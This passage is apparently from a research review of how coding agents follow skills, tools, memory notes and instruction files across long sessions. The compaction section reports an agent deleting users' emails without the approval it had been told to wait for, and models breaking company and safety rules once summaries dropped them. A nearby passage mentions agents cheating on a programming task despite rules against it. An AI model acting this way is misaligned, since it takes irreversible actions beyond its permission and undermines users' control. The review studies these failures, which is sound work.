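| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 62.5% | 96.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% | 62.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 63.8% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% | 57.1% |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill only about a third as often as Claude Opus 4.8, but followed skills equally well after opening them. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. How often a model opens the right skill therefore depends on the program around it as well as on the model.

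Multiplying the two Claude Code figures gives 60% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.1, but this leaves out steps that a model takes without opening the skill. GLM-5.1 must have taken many steps that way, because it completed 45.5% of the required steps across all its runs. Han and colleagues had tried to remove any step that a strong model would take anyway.

Han and colleagues also compared ordinary Codex skills, which are loaded on demand, with a version that put the whole procedure in the prompt from the start. The models used the skills more often in the second version, especially those with obscure names such as "moltbook-validator". When a model used a skill in both versions, it followed the steps about equally well. Loading a skill on demand therefore seems to affect mainly whether the model uses it.

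A skill's description can also influence an agent that never opens the skill. In *The Regression Tax* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill on only 5–14% of spreadsheet tasks. Some tasks it failed without a skill library but passed with one, and it opened no skill in 84–93% of those passes. Some of these gains must be luck, because the experiment ran each task only once per condition, as the review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out. An agent that solves a task half the time, with or without skills, will seem to benefit from them in a quarter of such comparisons. But if the effect is real, each new skill adds a little standing text that affects every session.

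### More skills, or more similar skills?

A larger library gives the model more skills to choose from and tends to contain more that look alike. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tried to separate the two effects. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, a list of 5 to 200 invented skills and a request that matched one of them, such as adding up some numbers. The models only had to name the matching skill. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200.

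Li fits the results with a curve, where N is the number of skills:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy in small libraries, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ is 83.5. The fitted curve declines gradually, giving an accuracy of about 67% for 50 skills, 42% for 100 and 20% for 200, although Li describes the decline as a sudden breakdown beyond a critical size, similar to the limits of human memory.

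Similarity increased with library size in this test. The 200 skills came from 40 categories of five, so each skill shares its category with four others in the full set, but with only 0.4 on average in a random selection of 20. Li therefore also built two kinds of 20-skill library. Both models always chose correctly when all 20 skills were distinct, but accuracy was 18–30% lower when the library consisted of ten skills and a look-alike for each, such as calculating an average instead of a sum.

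The length of the prompt seems to have mattered little. In another version of the experiment, Li included each skill's full instructions, which were about 30, 100 or 300 tokens long. With 150 skills, the longest instructions made the prompt about 40,000 tokens longer than the shortest did, but the accuracy curves largely overlapped.

Newer models cope with more skills, but they still have trouble when the wrong skills resemble the right ones. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) let models list, search and read real skill documents before naming the ones a task required. They scored the answers with F1, which is twice the number of correct skills chosen, divided by the sum of the number chosen and the number required. It is 1 for a perfect selection and falls if the model misses a skill or adds a wrong one. In one test they increased the number of distractors, which are skills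 the task doesn't need. In another they used 50 distractors throughout and varied the distractors' similarity to the right skills.

| Model | Distractors at which F1 had fallen by 0.10 | F1 with 50 unrelated distractors | F1 with 50 very similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 195 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 55 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | About 27 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

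For GPT-5.5, replacing 50 unrelated skills with 50 similar ones lowered F1 by 0.25, which is more than it lost when the library grew from no distractors to about 55. Library size also matters at the extreme. With 50,000 distractors, Opus 4.7 chose none of the right skills in 40% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 60%. Zhu and colleagues report only multiples of 10% for their largest libraries, which suggests about ten test cases per size, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. Some of the 50,000 real skills would probably also do the job as well as the intended ones, but choosing one of those counts as a mistake.

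Zhu and colleagues also had agents carry out whole tasks, first with only the right skills and then with five distractors added, three of them similar. Opus 4.7's selection score fell from 100% to 90%, and the share of key steps it followed fell from 86.5% to 77.2%. The lower selection score alone would reduce that share to about 77.9% (86.5% × 0.90), close to the observed result. This calculation was less accurate for other models. GPT-5.5 followed fewer steps than it predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed more steps with the distractors than without them, even though its selection score fell.

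Han and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which the model opens no skill. They installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the right one and choosing the rest at random. Performance fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, mostly for the weaker models, and then hardly changed. In nearly all the failures, the model opened no skill. It opened a wrong one in only a few percent of runs, mainly when that skill had a broad description, such as one about software architecture. The one-skill case may also be unusually easy, because the model can guess that the task calls for the only skill installed.

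### From choosing a skill to finishing the task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, created a set of tasks, each with hand-written skills. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* reports that these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent program. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed the published runs and found that the benefit was real, although somewhat smaller after they excluded three grading problems. They found no task on which the skills did statistically significant harm. But the agents received skills written for the task they were doing, so the benchmark doesn't test how well they choose from a large shared library.

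*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 84 of these tasks under conditions that made the choice harder step by step. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, did each task three times in each condition.

| Skills available | Tasks passed | Runs that loaded every hand-written skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | |
| Hand-written, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | |
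| Hand-written, agent chooses | 51.2% | 49% |
| Hand-written plus distractors, five in total | 43.5% | 31% |
| Search of 34,000 skills, including the hand-written ones | 40.1% | |
| Search of 34,000 skills, without the hand-written ones | 38.4% | |

The skills raised the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points when it had to load all of them, but by only eight points when it could choose from a list that included distractors. The list had only five skills, so it can't have been too long for the model to read. The gain probably shrank because the distractors looked plausible, since Liu and colleagues had picked them by searching for skills that suited the task. Searching the large collection lowered success further, because even the best search method put only 65.5% of the hand-written skills among its top five results.

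The other two models behaved differently. Kimi K2.5 opened skills more often than Claude, but ordering it to load them all didn't improve its results. Qwen3.5 did slightly better with distractors than without. The pass rates are also only indirect evidence about adherence, because an agent can solve the task without following the skill.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* also describes an experiment by Song and Wei that separates two sources of the loss. Expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the success rate of two Claude models by 21 percentage points. Song and Wei attribute 14 points to changes in which skills the agents opened, and seven to worse results with the same skills open. The second figure has a margin of error from −13 to 25, so the larger context may have done no harm. The total could also be too high. Song and Wei kept only combinations of task and model in which every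 hand-written skill had clearly helped. If they used the same runs to choose these cases and to set the baseline, lucky runs would have inflated the baseline and exaggerated the drop. The version of their paper that the review examined doesn't specify whether they did.

If confusion between skills is the main problem, descriptions that distinguish them should help. According to the same review, in one experiment with 26,262 skills, adding text on when each skill does not apply improved the search results and raised the share of tasks solved by 3.6 percentage points.

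Agents don't always do worse with a larger skill library, because it may contain a better skill for the task. *CaSKG* (2026) tests a search method that uses a map of relations between skills. On simulated household tasks, with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, MiniMax-M2.7 had its highest success rate at 1,000 skills and Qwen3.5 at 500.

Some experiments on library size mostly measure skill quality. In *SkillOps* (2026), the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills while the share of degraded ones rose from 15% to 90%. The number of sound skills therefore barely changed, from about 170 to 200, and the other added skills were redundant or broken. A neglected library might well grow this way, but the results can't show what adding good skills would do.

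### Tools

Tool definitions take up more space than skill descriptions because they include the inputs each tool accepts. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application connect to tools from many independent developers. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a deployment at PayPal where the tool definitions totaled 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window.

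*HumanMCP* (2026) measures how often a model picks the right tool when all the definitions are in its context. As the number of tools rose from 10 to 50 to 100, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 92.4% to 88.2%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97.8% to 91.9% to 88.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also lost about ten percentage points. These are small models that have long been superseded. Larger sets of tools also usually contain more similar ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of tools.

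In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents that operated a computer were less accurate and used tools less often when more tools were available. The tasks with more tools were also harder, so the number of tools may not be the cause.

A program can instead search the definitions and show the model only a shortlist. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 121 tools and found the right tool among the top three results 97.1% of the time. That figure measures only the search, and a model can still pick the wrong tool from the shortlist.

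A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right item but makes the model's choice harder. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a standard keyword search that returned ten results found the right item 94% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 66%. With 100 results, the search always found the right item, but accuracy fell to 50%. When the model received the right item, it made good use of it about 70% of the time with ten results and 50% with 100 (accuracy divided by the search's success rate). The paper also cites guidance from Anthropic that wrong choices are especially common among tools with similar names.

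The model's choice also depends on details unrelated to what the tools do. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) finds that the order in which tools appear strongly affects the choice, and that models tended to prefer tools whose descriptions explained their inputs. A new tool may therefore make the model choose an older one less often merely by changing the older tool's place in the list, or by having a more detailed description.

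### How memory systems lose corrections

In a typical memory system, a language model reads past conversations and writes short notes about them. A second model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new request arrives, the system computes its embedding, finds the notes whose embeddings are closest, and inserts a few of them into the prompt. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) compares five memory systems for Claude Code and describes each by the model that writes the notes, the model that computes the embeddings, and the retrieval settings. Other systems, including Claude Code's own memory, keep the notes in files for the agent to read.

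When a system searches its notes by similarity, new notes on the same subject should cause more trouble than unrelated ones. If the system inserts the five closest notes, a thousand new notes about travel won't displace a note on how to run the tests, but five new notes about testing might. An outdated preference is especially likely to compete with its replacement for a place, since both concern the same subject.

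A note can also be wrong from the start. Among other errors, *MemBubble* (2026) checks for treating a single request as a lasting preference. For example, if a user asks once for code in ANSI C, an old version of the C language, and the system notes that the user prefers C examples in that form, an agent that follows the note perfectly will annoy the user.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether coding agents act on past corrections. From 32 long transcripts of real coding sessions, they collected 142 cases in which an agent had done something that its user had corrected. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, and removed the preference itself from each task. Six models did the tasks with different kinds of help:

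| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in the store | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |

With Mem0, agents violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied. Memory failures explain only part of this, because agents still violated about 45% when they had every rule in front of them. With no rules at all, they violated 68.4%. Having the relevant rules raised adherence by 22.4 percentage points, while Mem0 raised it by 10.9. If Mem0's notes were as effective as written rules, it supplied the right one in about half of the cases. This estimate is rough because Mem0 stored the context of past corrections, not the tidy rules that Zhou and colleagues wrote.

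In the last two rows, agents did just as well with all 29 rules as with only the relevant ones, so the irrelevant rules did no measurable harm. A team with a few dozen corrections may be better off loading them all than relying on a search that misses many of them. When agents failed to follow a rule they had been given, they had often acknowledged it or repeated it in their plan, or had treated it as less important than finishing the task. Adding automatic checks during the work raised adherence to 70.1%.

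Zhou and colleagues then ran larger tests with simulated users, who corrected the agents during a first set of tasks and stayed silent during a second. This table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol violated their preferences in the second set:

| Memory system | ClawArena tasks | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| Mem0 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| PGMem | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| TellOnce | 39.2% | 12.6% |

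Zhou and colleagues developed TellOnce, which converts corrections into rules with stated conditions and, where possible, into checks. Every row uses the same model, so the differences come from how each system stores, selects and enforces preferences. In travel planning, PGMem violated far fewer preferences than Mem0, although both systems' memories came from the same kind of corrections on the same tasks.

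*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether agents follow preferences about how they should assist their user. Agents with memory systems that search for relevant notes did no better than agents with no memory. The systems sometimes stored the right preference but failed to retrieve it when the agent had to decide. Even when the researchers supplied the right preference directly, the models had difficulty departing from their usual way of interacting.

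These memory experiments show that agents often fail to follow stored preferences. None of them varies the number of stored notes while keeping their quality the same, so they can't show whether agents would follow the same preference more often if the store were smaller.

### Using an item where it doesn't belong

An agent can also load an item that has nothing to do with the task, or apply a preference too widely. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, file-based memory helped agents choose the right preference and notice when it had changed, but they still applied preferences in contexts where they didn't hold. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes several such mistakes. An agent may let a preference influence its answer to a factual question, apply one to the wrong person or audience, or trust an old preference over current evidence.

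These errors don't lower per-rule adherence, because that measure counts only rules that apply. A system can even raise its adherence by inserting more notes, since it will miss fewer relevant ones, but it will also misapply more irrelevant ones. Tests therefore need cases in which the right response is not to use the stored item.

Han and colleagues included 53 such tasks for skills, each on a skill's general subject but not calling for its procedure. The models that made the best use of applicable skills were often the worst at leaving the others closed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the needless openings on the tasks where models disagreed. By contrast, most models that Zhu and colleagues tested usually chose no skill when none applied, even with related ones in the library. Those models only had to name the skills they would use, and it may be easier to hold back then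 than in the middle of real work.

Irrelevant skills seem to hurt weaker models more. When Liu and colleagues removed the hand-written skills and left agents to search the other 34,000, Claude Opus 4.6 did three percentage points better than with no skills, while Kimi K2.5 did two points worse and Qwen3.5 about one point worse. These differences are small, but the researchers suggest that the weaker models wasted effort on unhelpful instructions.

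For memories, the closest comparison is in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026). An agent did the same 100 simulated household tasks with different records from a fixed store. It succeeded on 75% with records chosen for relevance and on 58% with random records of the same types and about the same length, so length can't explain the gap. But the comparison didn't include a run without records, so the random ones may have misled the agent or just failed to help it.

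## How adherence changes as the work gets longer and harder

The text after an instruction file keeps growing during a session as the agent reads files and runs commands. The task also makes the rules harder to follow, because the model has to solve the problem and keep to every rule in the same output. Rules that work for a quick fix may therefore fail in a session that lasts an afternoon, even if nobody has added more.

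### Rules over many turns

The first tests of long conversations added rules as the conversation went on. *Multi-IF*, a 2024 benchmark, extends IFEval prompts to three turns. According to Kutomanov's review, it adds one rule at the second turn and another at the third, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. *CAPITU* (2026) uses a similar design in Brazilian Portuguese. Over its three turns, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 100% to 96%, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 92% to 68%.

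Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, asked models about images for up to 20 turns and gradually introduced up to six rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Average per-rule adherence fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised adherence by 22.3 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that models had trouble finding rules scattered through the conversation. But repetition also puts the rules right before the answer, which might help even a model that could already find them. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o could usually reproduce earlier instructions almost word for word but often failed to apply them.

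In both designs, later turns have more rules, so the decline could come from the number of rules, the length of the conversation or both. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors. They collected 1,446 rules from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. A turn counted as a success only if the answer followed every rule in force.

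| Rules in force | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure for a single rule, a drop of more than 11%, seems to describe the best model and not the average.

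The first row holds the rules fixed, so length matters here. The drop in the second row can be larger without adherence to each rule falling any faster. If each of three rules kept 74% of its initial adherence and failures were independent, all-rules adherence would keep 0.74³ ≈ 41%, a larger drop (59%) than the one measured. However, models did worse with three rules when the rules arrived one at a time than at the same point in conversations that started with all three.

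Canaverde and colleagues also replaced the rule every ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. The decline depends on what has happened since the rule appeared, which for a rule in an instruction file is the whole session. After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start, perhaps because the conversation still contained answers written under the old rule.

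When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, so some models may have lost a first-turn rule. That can't explain the last row of the table, where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old, although the number of rules varied there. The judge model, GPT-oss-120B, also made mistakes. In a check on answers that other models were asked to write, it failed 11.5% of those meant to follow a rule and passed 0.7% of those meant to break one. At that rate, it would score perfect adherence to one rule at about 88%, and to three rules at about 69% if its errors were independent. But it judged each turn separately, so its errors should lower scores throughout the conversation and not create a decline.

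Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found no decline. The 14 models they tested followed a rule from the opening turn as often as one stated just before the final answer. But the conversations lasted four to ten turns, far fewer than 50, and the researchers scored only the final answer. They also had a strong model write the earlier replies in advance. In SEQUOR, the earlier replies were the tested model's own, so once a model broke a rule, the conversation contained an example of breaking it.

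In ComplexIF, agents also followed each rule 33% to 40% of the time as the number of rules rose from one to three, while the share of tasks in which they followed every rule fell from 33% to 13%. That fall seems to come from having more rules to satisfy at once, not from following each rule less often. However, Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. This filter probably removed more of the hard rules from the three-rule tasks than from the one-rule tasks, which could hide a decline in how often agents follow each rule.

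Discussion that adds no rules can also hurt performance. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), clarifying discussion that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points across eight models. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 still solved at least 85% of the coding tasks in every multi-turn version. These results measure task success, not adherence, but they suggest the decline may be smaller for current models doing the kind of work they were trained on. However, McMillan did measure a decline in adherence within coding sessions.

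### Harder tasks

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal kept the format rule fixed and gave the model more to do. Each prompt asked for a piece of writing that followed one rule, such as using only capital letters, and then added a second task. Code checked whether the output followed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% | 89% |
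| One trivia question | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| One arithmetic problem | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| A news article to summarise | 78% | 79% | 87% |

Mittal puts the loss in adherence at 2–21%. The loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of work, since DeepSeek and Llama followed instructions better with three arithmetic problems than with one. The margin of error for five problems is about 13 percentage points either way.

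Adherence fell most for rules that applied only at the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, adherence to a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Adherence to bans on particular words did not fall. Mittal compares this to human prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. A ban applies to every word as the model writes it, whereas the closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of words of other work. Each kind of rule had only six prompts, so the figures are rough.

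Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. The closing phrase belonged to the piece of writing, which came before the arithmetic, but the code looked for the phrase at the end of the whole response. A model that ended its essay with the phrase and then solved the problem had arguably obeyed, yet it would have failed the check.

The same doubt applies to Mittal's remedy, a second version of the prompt that stated the rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Adherence rose to 90–100%, often higher than with no added task. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do and could no longer mistake which part the rule covered. A smaller experiment tested the effect of the reminder alone, using prompts with one to five rules. Adherence to all the rules at once rose by just 2–6 percentage points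 on average, and in one combination it fell by 20 points.

That experiment also measures the effect of extra work more cleanly. With five rules, o4-mini followed all five in 55% of its answers when there was no arithmetic and 33% when three arithmetic problems were added. Llama's rate fell from 95% to 75%, and DeepSeek's stayed at 65%. These figures come from a single run with ten prompts per combination.

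Rules can also make the task itself harder. With a format rule in force, o4-mini got 27% of the three-problem sets right, compared with 93% of single problems without a rule. Some of that gap must come from having three problems to solve instead of one.

Long outputs cause similar trouble even without a second task. Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, in which the prompt specifies what must appear at particular places in an answer of 16,000 tokens or more. Models began to deviate from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2-72B, an older open model, met only 24% of these requirements at 16,000 tokens.

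### Do prohibitions fade faster than duties?

Mittal's results suggest that agents follow prohibitions more reliably than other kinds of rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* found the opposite in long sessions, where agents became less likely to follow prohibitions but kept following instructions to do something.

The two results are compatible because they cover different spans of work and different duties. The duties that Mittal found vulnerable had to be carried out only once, at the end of a single answer. The duties in the agent sessions had to be carried out at every turn, so the model could copy its own earlier answers. The paper on agent sessions argues that copying can't be the whole explanation, because the decline in compliance with prohibitions differs between models and grows with the number of turns.

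"Run the tests before committing" is a duty, but an agent may have to follow it only once, after hours of work, with no earlier examples in its context. Neither experiment tested that combination.

### When the program summarises the session

All these experiments were meant to keep the rule in the model's context. In a long enough session, compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

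What happens to a rule then depends on where it came from. Anthropic describes how Claude Code treats each kind:

| Standing instruction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| Project's main instruction file | The program reads it again from disk |
| Rules for particular paths, files in subdirectories | Only what the summary keeps, until the agent next opens a matching file |
| Skills the agent has opened | The program restores them, but cuts long ones short and drops the oldest if the total is too large |
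| Rules the user typed during the session | Only what the summary keeps |

Adding instructions can directly remove older ones. For example, an agent that has opened many skills may lose the earliest ones at the next compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation into a summary. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 where the rule remained. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with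 deletions from 30 to 13.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar split in seven models. No model broke a company rule or a general safety rule while the rule was in its context. After one compaction with a tight word limit, the models broke the rule 30% of the time. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. To exclude text length as the cause, Chen edited GLM-5.1's summaries by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back.

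The rule's source mattered here too. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the program preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. A program that reloads memories after compaction, as Claude Code does with its memory index, should avoid much of the increase for memory entries.

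### Which rules summaries lose

Estimates of how many rules survive summarising vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long contexts, mostly about 100,000 tokens, and the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules. But many of those contexts were made by joining separate conversations on similar topics, with a rule mentioned once near the start, and most of the summarising models were small. Summaries of shorter texts kept more rules, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent sessions.

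Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. They found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. A second judge model put the figure at about 75%. The losses were very uneven:

| What the user's constraint was about | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
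| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instructions on how to do the work. The agent can also recover many facts about the product from its own files, but a request to leave a directory alone may exist only in the conversation.

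Losses can build up because each summary draws on the previous one. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the program had instructed the models to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the models that omitted the most rules also wrote most of the late summaries, that could explain some of the increase.

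This experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to write that rule down.

Anthropic recommends putting any rule that has to survive compaction in the project's main instruction file. That protects the rule from a bad summary but makes the file longer for every session.

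## Tests of instruction files in coding agents

If the main instruction file is the safest place for a rule, developers have a reason to keep adding to it. The most direct test of whether this makes agents follow the older rules less often is to put one rule in a real instruction file, lengthen the file around it, and count how often a working agent follows the rule.

McMillan did this in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent wrote or changed 16,050 functions, the named blocks that make up a program. The rule told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs. After each session, a script compared the project with its earlier state and checked the first line of each function. In sessions without an instruction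 file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent did not add it by chance.

### One rule in files of 25 to 500 lines

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a small web project. McMillan usually changed one feature of the instruction files at a time and ran 50 sessions with each setup, ten on each of five tasks.

| What changed | Versions | Functions with the marker |
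|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The agent followed the rule least often with the shortest file. Adherence rose slightly between the 100-line and 250-line versions, whereas Anthropic's warning about files of more than 200 lines would imply a drop.

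The contradictory rule told the agent not to put ordinary comments inside functions. It had no visible effect, perhaps because the agent treated a specific marker with a stated purpose as an exception to a general preference for clean code.

Most of these percentages are each based on about 500 functions from only 50 sessions. The two for the contradictory rule combine two positions of the marker rule, so each is based on about 1,000 functions from 100 sessions. Functions in the same session tend to have the same outcome, and McMillan's statistical model allowed for this. McMillan estimated that the experiment had at least a 98% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points, but only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between file lengths.

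### Evidence that there is no effect

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors for two of the four features. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data, if there is an effect) / P(data, if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means the data are equally likely with or without an effect. Values well above 1 are evidence for an effect, and values well below 1 are evidence against it. The Bayes factor for file length was 0.096, so the data were about ten times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. For the contradictory rule it was 0.053, so the data were about 19 times as likely if the rule made no difference.

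The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect one expects. If the hypothesis that there is an effect allows for enormous ones, it predicts modest ones badly, and the Bayes factor falls. McMillan therefore repeated the calculation with four different assumptions about effect size. Under the assumption least favourable to the hypothesis of no effect, the data were still about five times as likely if length had no effect, and four and a half times as likely if the contradiction had no effect.

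The analysis of file length tested for a steady trend in adherence from short files to long ones. It is weaker evidence against other patterns, such as adherence that stays level up to 250 lines and then falls.

McMillan reports no such support for the other two features, the rule's position and the number of files. The results make effects much larger than six percentage points unlikely for these features, but the experiment could have missed smaller ones. For example, adherence was six points lower with files in subdirectories than with CLAUDE.md alone, which could be chance or a small real effect.

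### Omissions within a session

Adherence varied much more within sessions and between tasks than between instruction files. The odds that the agent would include the marker fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of including the marker (odds of 4 to 1) would have a 69% chance after ten more functions and a 56% chance after twenty.

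McMillan noticed this pattern while examining the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment. The decline was also far from uniform:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the marker | Change in odds per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an address that reports whether the site is running | 1.0 | 82.6% | |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% | |
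| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | None detected |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

The agent wrote similar numbers of functions in the dashboard and sidebar tasks, but adherence was 26.2 percentage points higher in the dashboard task. The decline can't explain this gap, because it was steeper in the dashboard task. Adherence was lower in the sidebar task from the start. For components, the building blocks of a page, the agent included the marker in 66% of the first three functions of a sidebar session, compared with 98% in a dashboard session.

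The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code. The agent had to apply the rule to modified functions as well as new ones, and the surrounding functions had no marker. Either factor could have lowered adherence, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan doesn't conclude that changing code is harder than writing new code.

In the dashboard task, adherence for components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the fourth to fifteenth and 14% after that. Adherence for pages and layouts stayed high. The decline may therefore come partly from the kinds of function that agents write late in a session. McMillan found that the mix of functions changed as sessions went on, but couldn't tell from the data whether this caused the decline.

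In sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still marked 55% of the functions after it, so it had not simply forgotten the rule. The agent repeats this duty many times and has its own earlier functions as examples. Agents kept up such duties well in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. They did not here, perhaps because each omission also leaves an example of a function without the marker.

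McMillan's totals imply that the agent marked every function in at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks. A developer who needs the marker on every function would consider almost all of those sessions failures, even though the agent marked well over half the functions.

### How far the result reaches

The longest file in the experiment had 500 lines, probably about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. That is as long as the top tenth of files in Zarzycki's census, so the result covers most public instruction files in terms of length. It doesn't cover files of several thousand lines, or cases where the context window already holds 100,000 tokens of code and command output when the rule applies.

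McMillan added text on the same topics as typical project files. It presumably included other rules, but apparently none about how a function should begin. The experiments on long lists of rules also suggest that such text would do little harm. A file with ten rules about the opening lines of a function would be a harder test.

Even with 25 lines, the agent left out the marker in 40% of functions. A long file did not cause those omissions, and trimming the file would not have prevented them. The low starting point also makes the result more convincing in one respect, because at 60–68%, adherence had plenty of room to fall. If the agent had followed the rule 99.9% of the time, the rule might have been too easy for extra text to matter.

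Absolute rates depend on the setting. With the same 250-line file, Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule 56.7% of the time on a larger project, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed it 54.9% of the time on the original project. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let the model reason before acting. In a quarter of its sessions, it also replied with a question instead of code, and those sessions ended there because nobody was present to answer.

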